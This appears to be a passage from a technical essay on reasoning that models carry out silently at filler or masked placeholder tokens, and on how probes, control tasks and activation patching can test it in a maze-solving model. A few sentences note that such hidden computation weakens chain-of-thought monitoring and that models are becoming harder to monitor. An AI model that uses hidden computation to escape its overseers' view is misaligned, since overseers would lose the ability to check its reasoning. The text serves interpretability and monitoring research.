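In a model with $L$ layers, each extra token adds $L$ hidden states, so the model can do more computation in parallel. It might recall one fact at one token and a second fact at the next. But another token can only use a result at a later layer than the one that produced it, so a chain of dependent steps can't span more than $L$ layers, however many filler tokens there are.

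Writing a result down removes this limit. Once the model has written (246, 246), those tokens enter the first layer, and the next step can use all the layers again. With $m$ written tokens, a chain can be roughly $m$ times as long. A placeholder is always the same token, so it carries nothing from the last layer back to the first.

*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, describes written steps as an external memory and the model's depth (its number of layers) as the main limit on reasoning without them. One small transformer in the survey finds paths through a tree by starting at the goal and climbing one level per layer, while using other tokens to track parallel branches. A model could search a maze picture in a similar way.

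A model's limited depth restricts how it can track its position through a masked trace. Suppose the model has computed the position at the first blank by layer 5. The second blank can use that position from layer 6, and the third can use the second's from layer 7, so each update takes at least one layer. The sample maze has only six moves, which should fit easily. On a much longer route, the model would have to combine several moves at once, as the models that tracked rearrangements did.

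The prose that remains after masking loosens the limit, because the model can read back its own directions and remarks about walls. A masked maze trace is therefore between pure filler and full written reasoning.

### From no benefit to benefit without training

In early tests, filler tokens did not help models. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning of commercial models with dots and saw no gain. A post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, reported the same for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, with filler such as "a b c d e" before a maths answer.

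In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed that the failure was not inevitable by training small transformers that did as well with filler as with written reasoning on certain tasks. As Brauer and colleagues point out, this worked only when the training included reasoning that splits into parallel parts. Around the same time, Goyal and colleagues found that pause tokens helped on many benchmarks if they were present throughout pretraining, but gave mixed results if they were introduced only in fine-tuning.

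Deng and colleagues (2024) instead removed the written reasoning altogether. They fine-tuned models on written steps and deleted the steps one at a time during training, so that the models had to carry out each missing step in their hidden states. Nothing replaced the deleted steps, so the text became shorter.

In *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning*, Aichberger and Hochreiter (2026) trained models to use short blocks of special tokens as a workspace. In the first stage of training, the model predicted the next written step after each block while an attention mask hid all earlier written steps. In the second, it predicted only the final answer. On school-level maths problems, versions of GPT-2 and Llama-3.2 did at least as well with this method as with earlier ways of reasoning without text.

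They added the mask because gradually swapping steps for blocks had worked poorly in preliminary experiments. The model could predict each step from the written ones before it, so training did little to make it use the blocks. A masked maze trace has the same weakness. Where the prose already gives a row or column, training does less to make the model keep that value at a placeholder.

*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) tested newer models that had no special training in using filler. The models had to answer without any written reasoning. On 907 mostly easy competition maths problems, counting from 1 to 300 before the answer raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51%. Dots, meaningless Latin text and repeats of the problem worked about as well. The gain was larger on generated arithmetic problems, where 100 numbers of filler raised accuracy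 from 46.8% to 58.7%. Greenblatt leaves open whether filler helps with anything besides arithmetic.

The benefit also varied a lot between models. DeepSeek V3 rose only from 16.7% to 18.0% on the arithmetic problems, which could easily be chance. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 53.2% to 31.8% with filler, though it rose to 68.3% when the prompt repeated the problem ten times. But in later tests by Greenblatt, which Brauer and colleagues cite, filler nearly doubled Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that chain three facts, from 18% to 34%. So finding no benefit with one model, task and type of filler is weak evidence about others.

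Silent reasoning in general has kept improving. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written steps, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), links this ability to pretraining, finding that base models that predict text better also reason better without written reasoning steps.

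### What a model does at a row of dots

Brauer and colleagues looked inside two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, to see what happens at filler tokens. Each prompt began with five examples, followed in the same format by a question, filler, and the word "Answer:". The table shows accuracy with and without filler.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
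| Sum of two facts | Atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter of a recalled name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | Variables defined in terms of one another | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Kimi K2 had a slightly easier version of the equations. On sums of two facts, filler turned about 9% of DeepSeek V3's answers from wrong to right, but the model's overall gain was small, so filler must also have turned others from right to wrong.

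Dots, and numbers or letters in order, worked about equally well, but numbers or letters in scrambled order did about ten points worse on the one-fact task. Very long filler reduced the benefit. Filler before the question gave no benefit, as expected, since those tokens can't attend to the question.

In these tests the filler was part of the prompt, whereas a model fine-tuned on masked traces writes its own placeholders. Brauer and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason in writing, to produce the filler itself, and it followed the format in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations was 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% with 25 numbers, compared with 28.7% without filler.

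#### Where the information goes

Attention patterns suggest that the filler relays information from the question to the answer. Without filler, the token that produces DeepSeek V3's answer places as much as 15.8% of its attention on the question. With 100 dots as filler, that share drops to 3–4% at the same layer, and 18% goes to the dots, which attend to the question.

The researchers examined the dots with the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to a hidden state from a middle layer to show which tokens that state makes most likely. For sums of two facts, the first number appeared at early dots and the second at later ones, and the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model was wrong, both numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not, which indicates that the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

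To test whether the model uses these numbers, the researchers took 500 pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. In each pair, they replaced the keys and values at one question's filler tokens with those from the other question, the donor. Keys and values are activations that a model stores at every token and that later tokens use through attention.

With 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the possible next tokens. The model gave that answer in only 13% of cases, or 22% when the donor run had been right and the original run wrong. On the equations, the donor's answer rose from 236th to 15th place. The model changed its answer in 35% of cases but gave the donor's answer in only 6%, so the transplant mostly disrupted the original calculation. One possible reason is that the answer token can still attend to the original question, which conflicts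 with the transplanted dots.

In a finer version of the test, using sums of two facts, the researchers transplanted only the 12 filler positions where the logit lens had often found the first number. The donor's answer rose by 65 places, compared with 70 when they transplanted all 53 positions and 12 when they transplanted the other 41. So the filler's content does affect the answer, mainly at the positions where it can be decoded, though it rarely determines the answer alone.

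#### Reading the hidden values without labels

Brauer and colleagues built a decoder that, unlike a probe, needs no labels. It applies the logit lens at every filler token in the second half of the layers, subtracts the average over all examples, and adds up the scores of each vocabulary token. A separate language model then takes the 50 highest-scoring tokens and predicts what the first model was processing.

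With the better of two judge models, the correct intermediate values were among the top two guesses in 82% to 94% of cases, depending on the task and model. These figures cover only questions that the model answered correctly. Without a judge, the range was 35% to 85%.

The judge might have relied partly on guesses from general knowledge, so the researchers checked. On DeepSeek V3's sums of two facts, the judge found both numbers in 82.3% of cases. Its score fell to 36.4% when it saw only the numerical tokens, and to 39.2% when it saw the full list with the two correct numbers replaced by random ones. The judge needed both the numbers and the context, such as fragments of element names. On the equations, where the variable names are nonsense, the judge barely raised the direct score of 82.1%.

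The equations also show that a model doesn't copy everything into the filler. The main intermediate value, which the model had to compute, was among the top five numbers in 95% of cases, but the starting value, which the prompt states, was there in only 22%. The Sudoku model likewise had little need to copy digits it could look up. In a maze, the start and goal are visible in the picture, so a low score at their placeholders would be less worrying than one at the cells in between.

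People who monitor models through their traces therefore can't treat an empty-looking trace as evidence that the model isn't computing. Several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are also weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

#### One pass spread over many tokens

Brauer and colleagues also compared filler with written reasoning. One of their problems starts with 50, doubles it to 100, subtracts 21 to get 79, doubles that to 158 and subtracts 29 to get 129. Without filler, these values all appear at the answer token, with earlier values in lower layers and later ones in higher layers. With 25 dots as filler, the values appear in the same layer order but are spread across the dots. With written reasoning, each value appears just before the model writes it.

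Filler computation therefore looks more like the model's ordinary single pass, with more room, than like a step-by-step derivation. This is expected given the limit on depth, though the researchers caution that the comparison rests on averaged pictures from one task. They also chose tasks whose intermediate values are single numbers or names, and the logit lens can only find information that the model expresses in terms of its vocabulary. The model might represent a maze position in another form, which is a reason to train a probe as well.

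If masked maze traces work in the same way, the model may be recomputing each position instead of updating the previous one, using the placeholder tokens for extra computation.

### A proof that written steps can move inside

These experiments show that some models compute at filler tokens, but not how training could produce the ability. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, prove that it can for one problem, called parity. The input is a list of $n$ values $b_1, \dots, b_n$, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the answer is the product of $k$ of them:

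$$y = \prod_{j \in S} b_j$$

The model has to learn the secret set $S$ from examples. This is very hard from answers alone, because a model that has found only part of $S$ still does no better than guessing. Written steps make it manageable. With $k = 8$, the trace can multiply the eight values in pairs to get four products, multiply those in pairs to get two, and then multiply the last two together.

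Training starts with all of these products visible. It then replaces the first four with zeros, then the next two, until only the answer is left. At each stage, another layer of the model learns to compute the missing level. Huang and colleagues prove that a model with $\log_2 k$ layers learns the task this way from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with $n$, as it does when the reasoning is written out. Eight values take three layers and three stages, whereas removing the steps one at a time, as Deng and colleagues did, would take seven stages.

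The proof depends on a model designed for the problem:

- Attention depends only on where a token is, and a mask makes each level read from the levels below it.
- A fixed function multiplies two values, so the model only has to learn which ones to combine.
- The number of layers matches the number of levels exactly, and $k$ is a power of two.
- After each training step, the procedure rounds the attention weights to whole numbers.

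BAGEL has none of these aids, and Wu and colleagues masked all the coordinates from the start instead of in stages. But BAGEL had extensive pretraining, while the model in the proof starts from zero. The result makes it more plausible that a network can absorb written steps, but it doesn't show that BAGEL did.

The proof also keeps the zeros in the sequence instead of deleting the steps. The zeros give the model positions where it can compute all the products of one level at the same time. Deng and colleagues' shorter sequences don't have these positions, so masking and deletion are different experiments, even though both remove the same information.

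### Deleting the placeholder or adding more

Masking usually removes some tokens along with the written value. Two more kinds of trace would separate these effects.

| Trace | Written coordinates to read back | Extra tokens at each blank |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Yes | As many as the coordinates need |
| Several placeholders | No | About the same number |
| One placeholder | No | One |
| Deleted | No | None |

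The first two rows differ mainly in the written value, and the last two mainly in whether the model has a token to compute at. In a deleted trace, "I will follow this path until I reach ▢" could become "I will follow this path to its end". The other versions should then use the same rewording, followed by the blank, so that the prose stays identical.

If deleting the placeholder lowers accuracy, the placeholder was useful, though perhaps only as room for planning the route. If accuracy stays the same, the model may not need the position, or it may store the position at a neighbouring word. Probing the neighbouring words can help distinguish these two cases. The probe also works on text that keeps the placeholder, because the word "reach" comes earlier and its hidden state can't depend on the placeholder. If the position is already decodable at "reach", the model doesn't need the placeholder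 to compute it.

It also makes sense to try several numbers of placeholders per blank, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, since the benefit of filler rises with length at first and then falls. Every blank in a trace should have the same number, so that the count doesn't leak information about the masked coordinates, and each number needs its own fine-tuned copy of the model.

Route length should also matter. More placeholders let the model examine several corridors at once, but they don't allow a longer chain of updates. If the masked model updates its position one blank at a time, extra placeholders might help it on short routes, but the model with written coordinates should outperform it on longer ones.

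## Training the probe and checking that it does not do the work itself

A probe's score depends on what the hidden states contain and on how much the probe can work out from them. Only the first is evidence about the model, so researchers mostly try to limit or measure the second. They label the hidden state at every placeholder with the true cell and train one probe per layer, keeping all traces of a maze on the same side of the split. Before training, they should rescale the hidden states so that each of their numbers has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the training mazes. They also need two other sets of mazes: a validation set for choosing the best layer and the size of the probe, and a test set that they use only once, for the final score. The separate test set is needed because the best score among many layers is usually partly due to luck.

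Side by side, the column scores of a linear and a two-layer probe are:

$$s_{\text{linear}} = Wz + b, \qquad s_{\text{two-layer}} = W_2\max(0,\,W_1z + b_1) + b_2$$

The function $\max(0,\cdot)$ replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the probe detect combinations of features that a weighted sum can't. Both probes turn the score $s_k$ for column $k$ into a probability, $p_k = e^{s_k}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$. Training adjusts the weights to make $-\log p_k$ small for the true column.

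### Accuracy for a coordinate, a cell and a route

The average accuracy that Wu and colleagues report doesn't determine the share of cells with both coordinates correct. If each coordinate is correct 90% of the time, that share can be anywhere from 80% to 90%, depending on how often both coordinates are wrong for the same cell.

A more extreme case is a model that is always one move behind. Each move in a maze changes either the column or the row, so the previous cell shares exactly one coordinate with the current cell. At the first mention of each new cell, a probe that always identified the previous cell would average 50% accuracy per coordinate, well above the 20% expected from guessing, but would never identify the current cell.

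Whole routes are even harder to recover. The sample trace has five blanks between the start and the goal. If the probe finds each cell 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all five right in 59% of mazes. At 80% per cell, it gets all five right in 33%.

### What a large probe could work out by itself

The probe in the maze experiment was big. *Planning with Unified Multimodal Models* (2025), another study that uses BAGEL, describes the model's components as initialised from Qwen2.5-7B, whose hidden states have 3,584 numbers. With 4,096 hidden units and ten output scores, the probe therefore has

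$$3{,}584 \times 4{,}096 + 4{,}096 \times 10 \approx 14.7 \text{ million}$$

weights, or twice that if each coordinate had its own network. A linear probe for both coordinates has 35,840. Even if all 8,448 training mazes had supplied eleven placeholders each, the probe would have had only about 74,000 training examples, or one for every 200 weights.

Memorising its training examples would not help the probe much on new mazes. The bigger danger is that the probe learns a rule that also works on new mazes, and computes the position from separate pieces of information that the model never combined. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) describes this as the concern that a larger probe may "learn the task". *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews this and other long-standing problems with the method.

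Even a linear probe can do some arithmetic. Suppose the hidden state contains the starting column $x_0$ and the net number of columns moved to the right, $d$, but the model has never added them. The probe can give column $k$ the score

$$s_k = 2k(x_0 + d) - k^2$$

which is highest for the column nearest to $x_0 + d$. It has then done the addition itself.

Masked maze traces don't give distances, so the probe would also have to use the walls. A two-layer probe could do that for a single move. One hidden unit could respond only when five things are true: the previous cell is (3, 1), the direction is down, the two passages on the way to (3, 3) are open, and there is a wall below (3, 3). If each fact is a number $c_i$ that is 1 when true and 0 when false, that unit is

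$$\max(0,\; c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + c_4 + c_5 - 4)$$

Each of the 25 cells shares a row or column with eight others, so 200 such units cover every straight move in the grid. The probe is large enough to hold many times that number.

In this case the model would still have computed the previous cell. To do all the work itself, the probe would have to follow the route from the start. Each turn leaves four possible cells to stop at, so there are up to 800 routes of two moves, 3,200 of three and 12,800 of four. A probe with one unit per route would run out of units before the fourth move, and the sample route has six moves. Training might find a method that needs fewer units, but the probe seems unlikely to have followed whole routes unaided.

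A probe could take a shortcut that needs fewer units if the model has already found the route from the picture. The model's hidden state might then contain the list of waypoints and the current step number, without marking which waypoint is current. The probe could look up the current waypoint with one unit for each combination of step and cell, which takes 175 units for seven waypoints and 25 cells.

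### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure what a probe can learn without help from the model. Their probes read hidden states from ELMo, an early language model, and labelled each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random label from the same 45 and used that label wherever the word appeared. Nothing about English explains these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

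$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A two-layer probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was almost no better at the real task but much better at learning the random labels. With its hidden layer cut to ten units, it still scored 97.2% on the real task, and its selectivity rose to 16.6. Dropout, a common way of restraining networks by randomly switching off some of their inputs and units during training, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

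This recipe needs a change for masked mazes. The placeholder is always the same word, so it would always get the same random label, and any probe would score 100%. Researchers could instead assign a random cell to each combination of blank number and latest direction, and use the same assignments in every maze. Eleven blanks and four directions give up to 44 combinations. The results for the column might look like this (the figures are invented):

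| Probe | True column | Random column | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 93% | 45% | 48 |
| Two layers, 10 hidden units | 96% | 58% | 38 |
| Two layers, 4,096 hidden units | 98% | 95% | 3 |

With figures like these, the ten-unit probe would be the most trustworthy. The largest probe scores two points higher on the true column, but it can learn almost any rule that connects the text to a column.

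Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify each word more easily from the first layer and use its identity as a shortcut. A curve of accuracy by layer, like the one for BAGEL, could partly reflect how easily a probe can identify the surrounding words at each layer.

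Control tasks have known weaknesses, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents them as the way to check whether a probe's accuracy reflects the model. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran a control task on a model with random weights, and accuracy dropped substantially. The control score therefore depends on the hidden states as well as the probe, so a low score doesn't prove that the probe is weak. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for a control task is a "pure memorizer", which looks up known words and guesses the most frequent label for the rest.

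That objection matters a lot for mazes. A probe that can't memorise 44 arbitrary cells may still be able to add up moves, because addition follows a simple rule. High selectivity therefore makes it less likely that the probe is memorising, but it doesn't rule out the more worrying possibility that the probe adds up the moves itself.

Using only linear probes isn't a complete answer either. The first Othello probes did poorly when they were linear, until other researchers relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours". Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, found a similar gap in DIAMOND, a model that learns to simulate Atari games. Zhang scored the probes with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. At one late layer, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position in the game Breakout scored −0.27 and a nonlinear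 one 0.91. (Zhang calls the difference between nonlinear and linear probes a "selectivity gap", which is not the selectivity of Hewitt and Liang.)

The practical solution is to report accuracy for probes of several sizes, such as a linear probe and two-layer probes with 10, 100 and 4,096 hidden units. If ten units are enough for near-perfect accuracy, the size of the original probe hardly matters. If accuracy is poor until the probe has thousands of units, the probe is probably computing much of the result itself.

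### Why random weights are a weak control

The chance-level score on BAGEL with random weights counts against the explanation that the probe can get the position from any scrambled version of the input. But random layers may also destroy information that a trained model could use.

Zhang's results for Breakout show the problem clearly. The table compares probes on a random network, on raw screen pixels, and on IRIS, another model that simulates the game.

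| What the probe reads | Ball, horizontal position | Paddle position |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | −1.21 | −1.14 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | 0.9989 |
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.9994 |

IRIS improves on the pixels for the ball's position. For the paddle, a simple probe could already read the position from the pixels. The random network destroyed that readable form, so comparing IRIS only with the random network makes it seem to have learned both positions.

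A random language model probably damages a maze trace in the same way. Its attention tends to spread thinly over everything before the placeholder, including the picture, so a word like "down" or "boundary" contributes little to the hidden state there. Only a trained model that doesn't see the picture, such as the text-only baselines described earlier, can show how many positions can be inferred from the words.

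Random baselines can also be misleadingly strong. Hewitt and Liang tested an untrained network that kept ELMo's trained word vectors, and a linear probe on it scored 96.3% on parts of speech, almost as high as on ELMo's second layer. Knowing the word is often enough to guess its part of speech. The probe's selectivity was only 20.6 on the untrained network, compared with 31.4 on the second layer, which suggests that the probe relied more on word identity in the untrained network. The strength of a random baseline depends on which parts of the model stay trained.

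### A decoder that keeps track of the story

Even a small probe can do too much of the work itself. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* compares decoders that predict which room each object is in after each sentence of a story. The decoders all read the same frozen hidden states, taken from the 14th layer of Qwen2.5-7B at the end of each sentence.

The simplest decoder is a linear probe for each object's room. The others use two sets of predictions, the location $P$ of each person and the holder $H$ of each object, and combine them with a fixed rule for the object's location $O$ after sentence $t$:

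$$O_t = \begin{cases} P_{H_t,\,t} & \text{if somebody holds the object} \\ O_{t-1} & \text{if nobody does} \end{cases}$$

The probes differ in how they treat time. One predicts people and holders separately at each sentence. Another chooses the most likely sequence of states for the whole story, using fixed scores for how often one state follows another. A third lets those scores depend on the hidden state at each sentence, so it can detect changes.

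| Decoder | Object locations right | Stories with every location right |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for the object's room | 42.0% | 0.0% |
| People and holders, each sentence separately | 46.2% | 0.1% |
| People and holders, fixed transitions | 67.4% | 3.5% |
| People and holders, transitions that depend on the sentence | 98.1% | 82.8% |

The hidden states are the same in every row, so the jump from 42.0% to 98.1% comes from the decoders and their extra labels. If Mary walks to the kitchen and the next ten sentences are about John, a probe on the tenth sentence has to find her location in that sentence's hidden state alone. The best decoder only has to recognise the sentence where she moved and carry her location forward.

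In a control in the same paper, the best decoder received only the input vectors for the words of the current sentence, before the language model had processed them. These vectors contain nothing about earlier sentences, yet the decoder reached 98.5% by keeping track of those sentences itself. The 98.1% is therefore no evidence that Qwen tracks the objects. The 42.0% better indicates what a simple probe can read from one hidden state, although the model might still work out a location later, when a question requires it.

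The best decoder has 3.8 million weights, about a quarter as many as the probe for BAGEL. It was so capable because it had access to the whole sequence and a built-in rule for updating the state. The BAGEL probe had neither, since it read one placeholder at a time. This is a strength of the maze experiment that anyone trying to improve a weak maze probe could easily lose. Given the map and the starting cell, a decoder that only recognised "up", "down", "left" and "right" at each step could find every place where a wall ends a move, regardless of what the model represented.

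### Changing what the instructions mean

A single hidden state can still contain a record of the text for the probe to interpret. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, designed a control for this problem, using a task similar to a maze. A robot on an eight-by-eight grid follows five instructions: move, turn right, turn left, put down a marker and pick one up. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 500,000 short programs. Before each program came five pairs of grids showing the states before and after it ran, but never the states in between.

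The trained model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new before-and-after examples. Jin and Rinard then trained probes to predict the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle after each instruction the model wrote. If the probes succeed, the model may represent these states, or it may keep a list of the instructions so far that the probe has learned to execute. They call the second possibility the syntactic record hypothesis.

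To test whether the hidden states contain the robot's real state or only a list of instructions, the researchers changed the meaning of the instructions and left the programs and hidden states alone. In the "flip" version, "turn right" means turn left and vice versa. In the "adversarial" version, all five instructions change meaning; for example, "turn right" means move. The researchers ran each program again under the new meanings and trained new probes to find the resulting states. If the hidden states contain only the instructions, a probe should learn to execute them about equally easily under any of these meanings. If they contain the robot's real state, the states under the original meaning should be easier to decode.

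The table shows the scores for the current state, each an average over the three properties (a geometric mean).

| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The probes were always more accurate on the original meaning than on the altered ones, and Jin and Rinard reject the hypothesis that the model only keeps a record of the instructions. But the largest probe reached 76.1% accuracy on meanings that the model had never learned, so most of its 82.3% on the original meaning is not by itself evidence that the model understands. The evidence is the gap between the two accuracies, which was smaller for the largest probe than for the linear one under both alternatives. A strong probe can execute a list of instructions, or translate the real state into the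 altered one, with little help from the model.

The control also revealed a false positive. About a fifth of the way through training, the model wrote the same program for every example, a row of nine instructions to pick up a marker. Probes seemed to do well around this stage because they had so few programs to interpret, but their advantage over the flip version was close to zero.

Random labels couldn't have replaced this test because they remove the rule that connects instructions to states. A probe that executes instructions would therefore fail on them, just as a weak probe would.

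The comparison is fair only if the altered meaning isn't harder in its own right. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, state this precisely. Let $A(m, n)$ be the accuracy when the model trained on meaning $m$ and the probe looks for states under meaning $n$, with $o$ for the original and $a$ for the alternative. The alternative is a valid baseline if

$$A(a,a) \ge A(o,o) \quad\text{and}\quad A(o,a) \ge A(a,o)$$

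The first condition requires the alternative to be at least as easy to decode when model and probe agree, and the second requires the same when they disagree. It follows from the second that

$$A(o,o) - A(a,o) \;\ge\; A(o,o) - A(o,a)$$

The left side is the contribution of training the model on the original meaning. Measuring it would require training another model, while measuring the right side requires only a second probe. If the right side is positive, the left side must be too.

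### The same control for a masked maze

For BAGEL, the simplest version would swap left and right. The traces, pictures and hidden states stay the same. A program starts the traveller at the same cell of the same maze, but reads "right" as left and "left" as right, and keeps the traveller in place when a wall blocks the way. In the sample maze, the first move normally goes right from (2, 1) to (3, 1). With the directions swapped, a wall blocks that move and the traveller stays at (2, 1). The next move, down, then leads into the dead end below the start instead of down the long corridor.

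A second probe learns to find these altered cells from the same hidden states. Like the first probe, it can use the start, the walls and the direction words. If the hidden states contain only those, the two probes should do about equally well. The scores should cover only the placeholders where the true and altered cells differ, since including the start and goal would shrink the gap between the probes.

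Unlike the robot programs, the mazes have masked prose that describes walls and boundaries around the true cell, which helps the first probe and misleads the second. That would produce a gap between the probes even if the model tracked nothing. The test therefore needs traces with only directions and placeholders, and a copy of the model fine-tuned on them.

The true cells are also easier to predict from the picture, because they lie on the way to the goal. Traces of random walks through the maze would remove this advantage, since the picture alone would no longer determine the route.

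The altered traveller will often be stuck against a wall, which makes its position easier to guess. This is acceptable because a gap in favour of the true cells is more convincing when the alternative is easier. But if the alternative is too easy, it could hide a real gap. Researchers could check for this by training a small separate network to compute both kinds of cell directly from the map and the moves, then comparing its scores on the two.

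They could also measure all four accuracies instead of assuming that the two conditions hold. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned BAGEL on eight GPUs, so training a second copy on traces with "left" and "right" swapped is realistic. Because BAGEL learned the usual meanings of these words in pretraining, the second copy may learn more slowly and need extra training before the comparison is fair.

The result would be most useful for the linear and ten-unit probes. If they found 95% of the true cells and 60% of the altered ones, the position would be present in a form that a small probe can read, and the same probe would have much more trouble finding cells altered by a rule that BAGEL never learned. If the 4,096-unit probe found 98% of both, its near-perfect score on the true cells would mostly reflect what the probe itself can learn.

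## Testing whether the model uses the decoded position

Before fine-tuning, BAGEL solved none of the 480 test mazes, yet the probe that Wu and colleagues trained on its hidden states recovered positions more often than chance. A decodable position was therefore not enough to solve a maze. The model may have ignored the position, but there are other possible reasons for the failure.

BAGEL may have failed the mazes because of the answer format, a list of waypoints in tagged image coordinates. Some much stronger models also did badly on the mazes but better on Sokoban puzzles, where the answer is a plain list of moves. OpenAI's o3 solved 0% of the mazes and 36% of the Sokoban puzzles, and GPT 5.1 solved 0.6% and 62.8%, so these models probably had trouble with the coordinates rather than with finding a route. But BAGEL solved only one of the 480 Sokoban puzzles (0.2%), so the format is unlikely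 to be the whole explanation.

The model may also have been poor at choosing moves. During the probing it was probably given correct traces to read, whereas in the test it had to choose the moves itself. A model that picks the right direction 60% of the time completes a six-move route in about 5% of attempts, or about 22 of the 480 mazes. At 30%, it would probably solve none.

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of questions about cause and effect, reports that probes could read the right answer from a model's hidden states with at least 94% accuracy. The model nearly always chose correctly between options A and B, but it often answered wrongly when it had to say yes or no. Researchers could run a similar check on BAGEL by stopping a masked trace at a placeholder and offering the possible directions as lettered options. If the untrained model chose well, the format would be the main problem.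 Otherwise, the model might be ignoring the position or might not know how to plan from it. To find out whether the position affects the choice at all, researchers have to change its representation inside the model.

### Swapping one hidden state in a maze

The most direct method is activation patching, which replaces a hidden state in one run of the model with the hidden state from another run. An invented five-by-five maze shows how this could work for a masked position. It has two branches that meet at (3, 5), in the middle of the bottom row:

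- The left branch goes from (2, 1) down to (2, 3), left to (1, 3), down to (1, 5) and right to (3, 5).
- The right branch goes from (4, 1) down to (4, 3), right to (5, 3), down to (5, 5) and left to (3, 5).

A dead end also leads left from (4, 3) to (3, 3). No other passage connects the branches. The experiment needs three runs in this maze.

| Run | Start | Goal | Cell at the blank | Correct next move |
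|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | (3, 5) | (2, 3) | Left |
| Donor | (4, 1) | (3, 3) | (4, 3) | Left |
| Reference | (4, 1) | (3, 5) | (4, 3) | Right |

With the region words removed, all three traces can have the same text up to the blank: "I will go down until I reach ▢". The swap then takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the donor and save its hidden state at the blank, at one layer.
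2. Run it on the original and put the saved state in the same place.
3. Let the model continue from there, and add the words "From here I will go".
4. Compare the probabilities of "left" and "right", then let the model finish the trace and list its waypoints.

If the model uses the position in the swapped state, it should now choose "right", which leads from (4, 3) to the original goal. A wall blocks that move from (2, 3), and the donor's next move is left, so a model that follows a stored route or copies the donor's next move would choose "left". The reverse swap would not distinguish these possibilities, because the route from (2, 3) to the donor's goal also starts with a move left.

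A model that relies on the swapped position throughout should also list the final path as (2, 1), (4, 3), (5, 3), (5, 5) and (3, 5), because the picture still shows the start at (2, 1). The first step of that path goes through walls. If the model chooses "right" but then lists the original route, it uses the swapped position for its next move and gets the waypoints from somewhere else.

The size of the effect matters as well as the chosen word. Let $m$ be the log-probability of "right" minus that of "left". The recovered fraction is

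$$F = \frac{m_{\text{swapped}} - m_{\text{original}}}{m_{\text{reference}} - m_{\text{original}}}$$

$F$ is 0 if the swap changes nothing and 1 if the model behaves as it does in the reference run. If $m$ were −4 in the original run, 4 in the reference run and 2 after the swap, $F$ would be 6/8, or 0.75.

Most patching studies use only two runs. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), which applies patching to models that reason without words, describes a "clean" run that gives the correct answer and a "corrupted" run that fails on a changed input. If a hidden state from the clean run restores the correct answer in the corrupted run, it carries information the model needs. In the maze, a separate donor run helps because a state from the reference run could contain "right" as a planned move, without the model using the position.

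### Shifting and erasing the position

Another method edits the hidden state along directions that a probe has found, as researchers did with the boards in Othello-GPT. In the invented maze, (2, 3) and (4, 3) are in the same row, so only the column has to change. If $w_k$ is the linear probe's weight vector for column $k$, the edited state is

$$z' = z + \alpha\,(w_4 - w_2)$$

Adding $\alpha(w_4 - w_2)$ to the hidden state raises the probe's score for column 4 relative to column 2 by $\alpha\lVert w_4 - w_2\rVert^2$. If column 2 was ahead by 6 points and $\lVert w_4 - w_2\rVert^2$ is 3, $\alpha$ must be greater than 2. It should be no larger than necessary, because a large edit can disrupt the model in other ways. Unlike a swap, this edit leaves most of the hidden state unchanged and doesn't bring in a donor's goal or plan. But it depends on the probe having found a direction the model uses.

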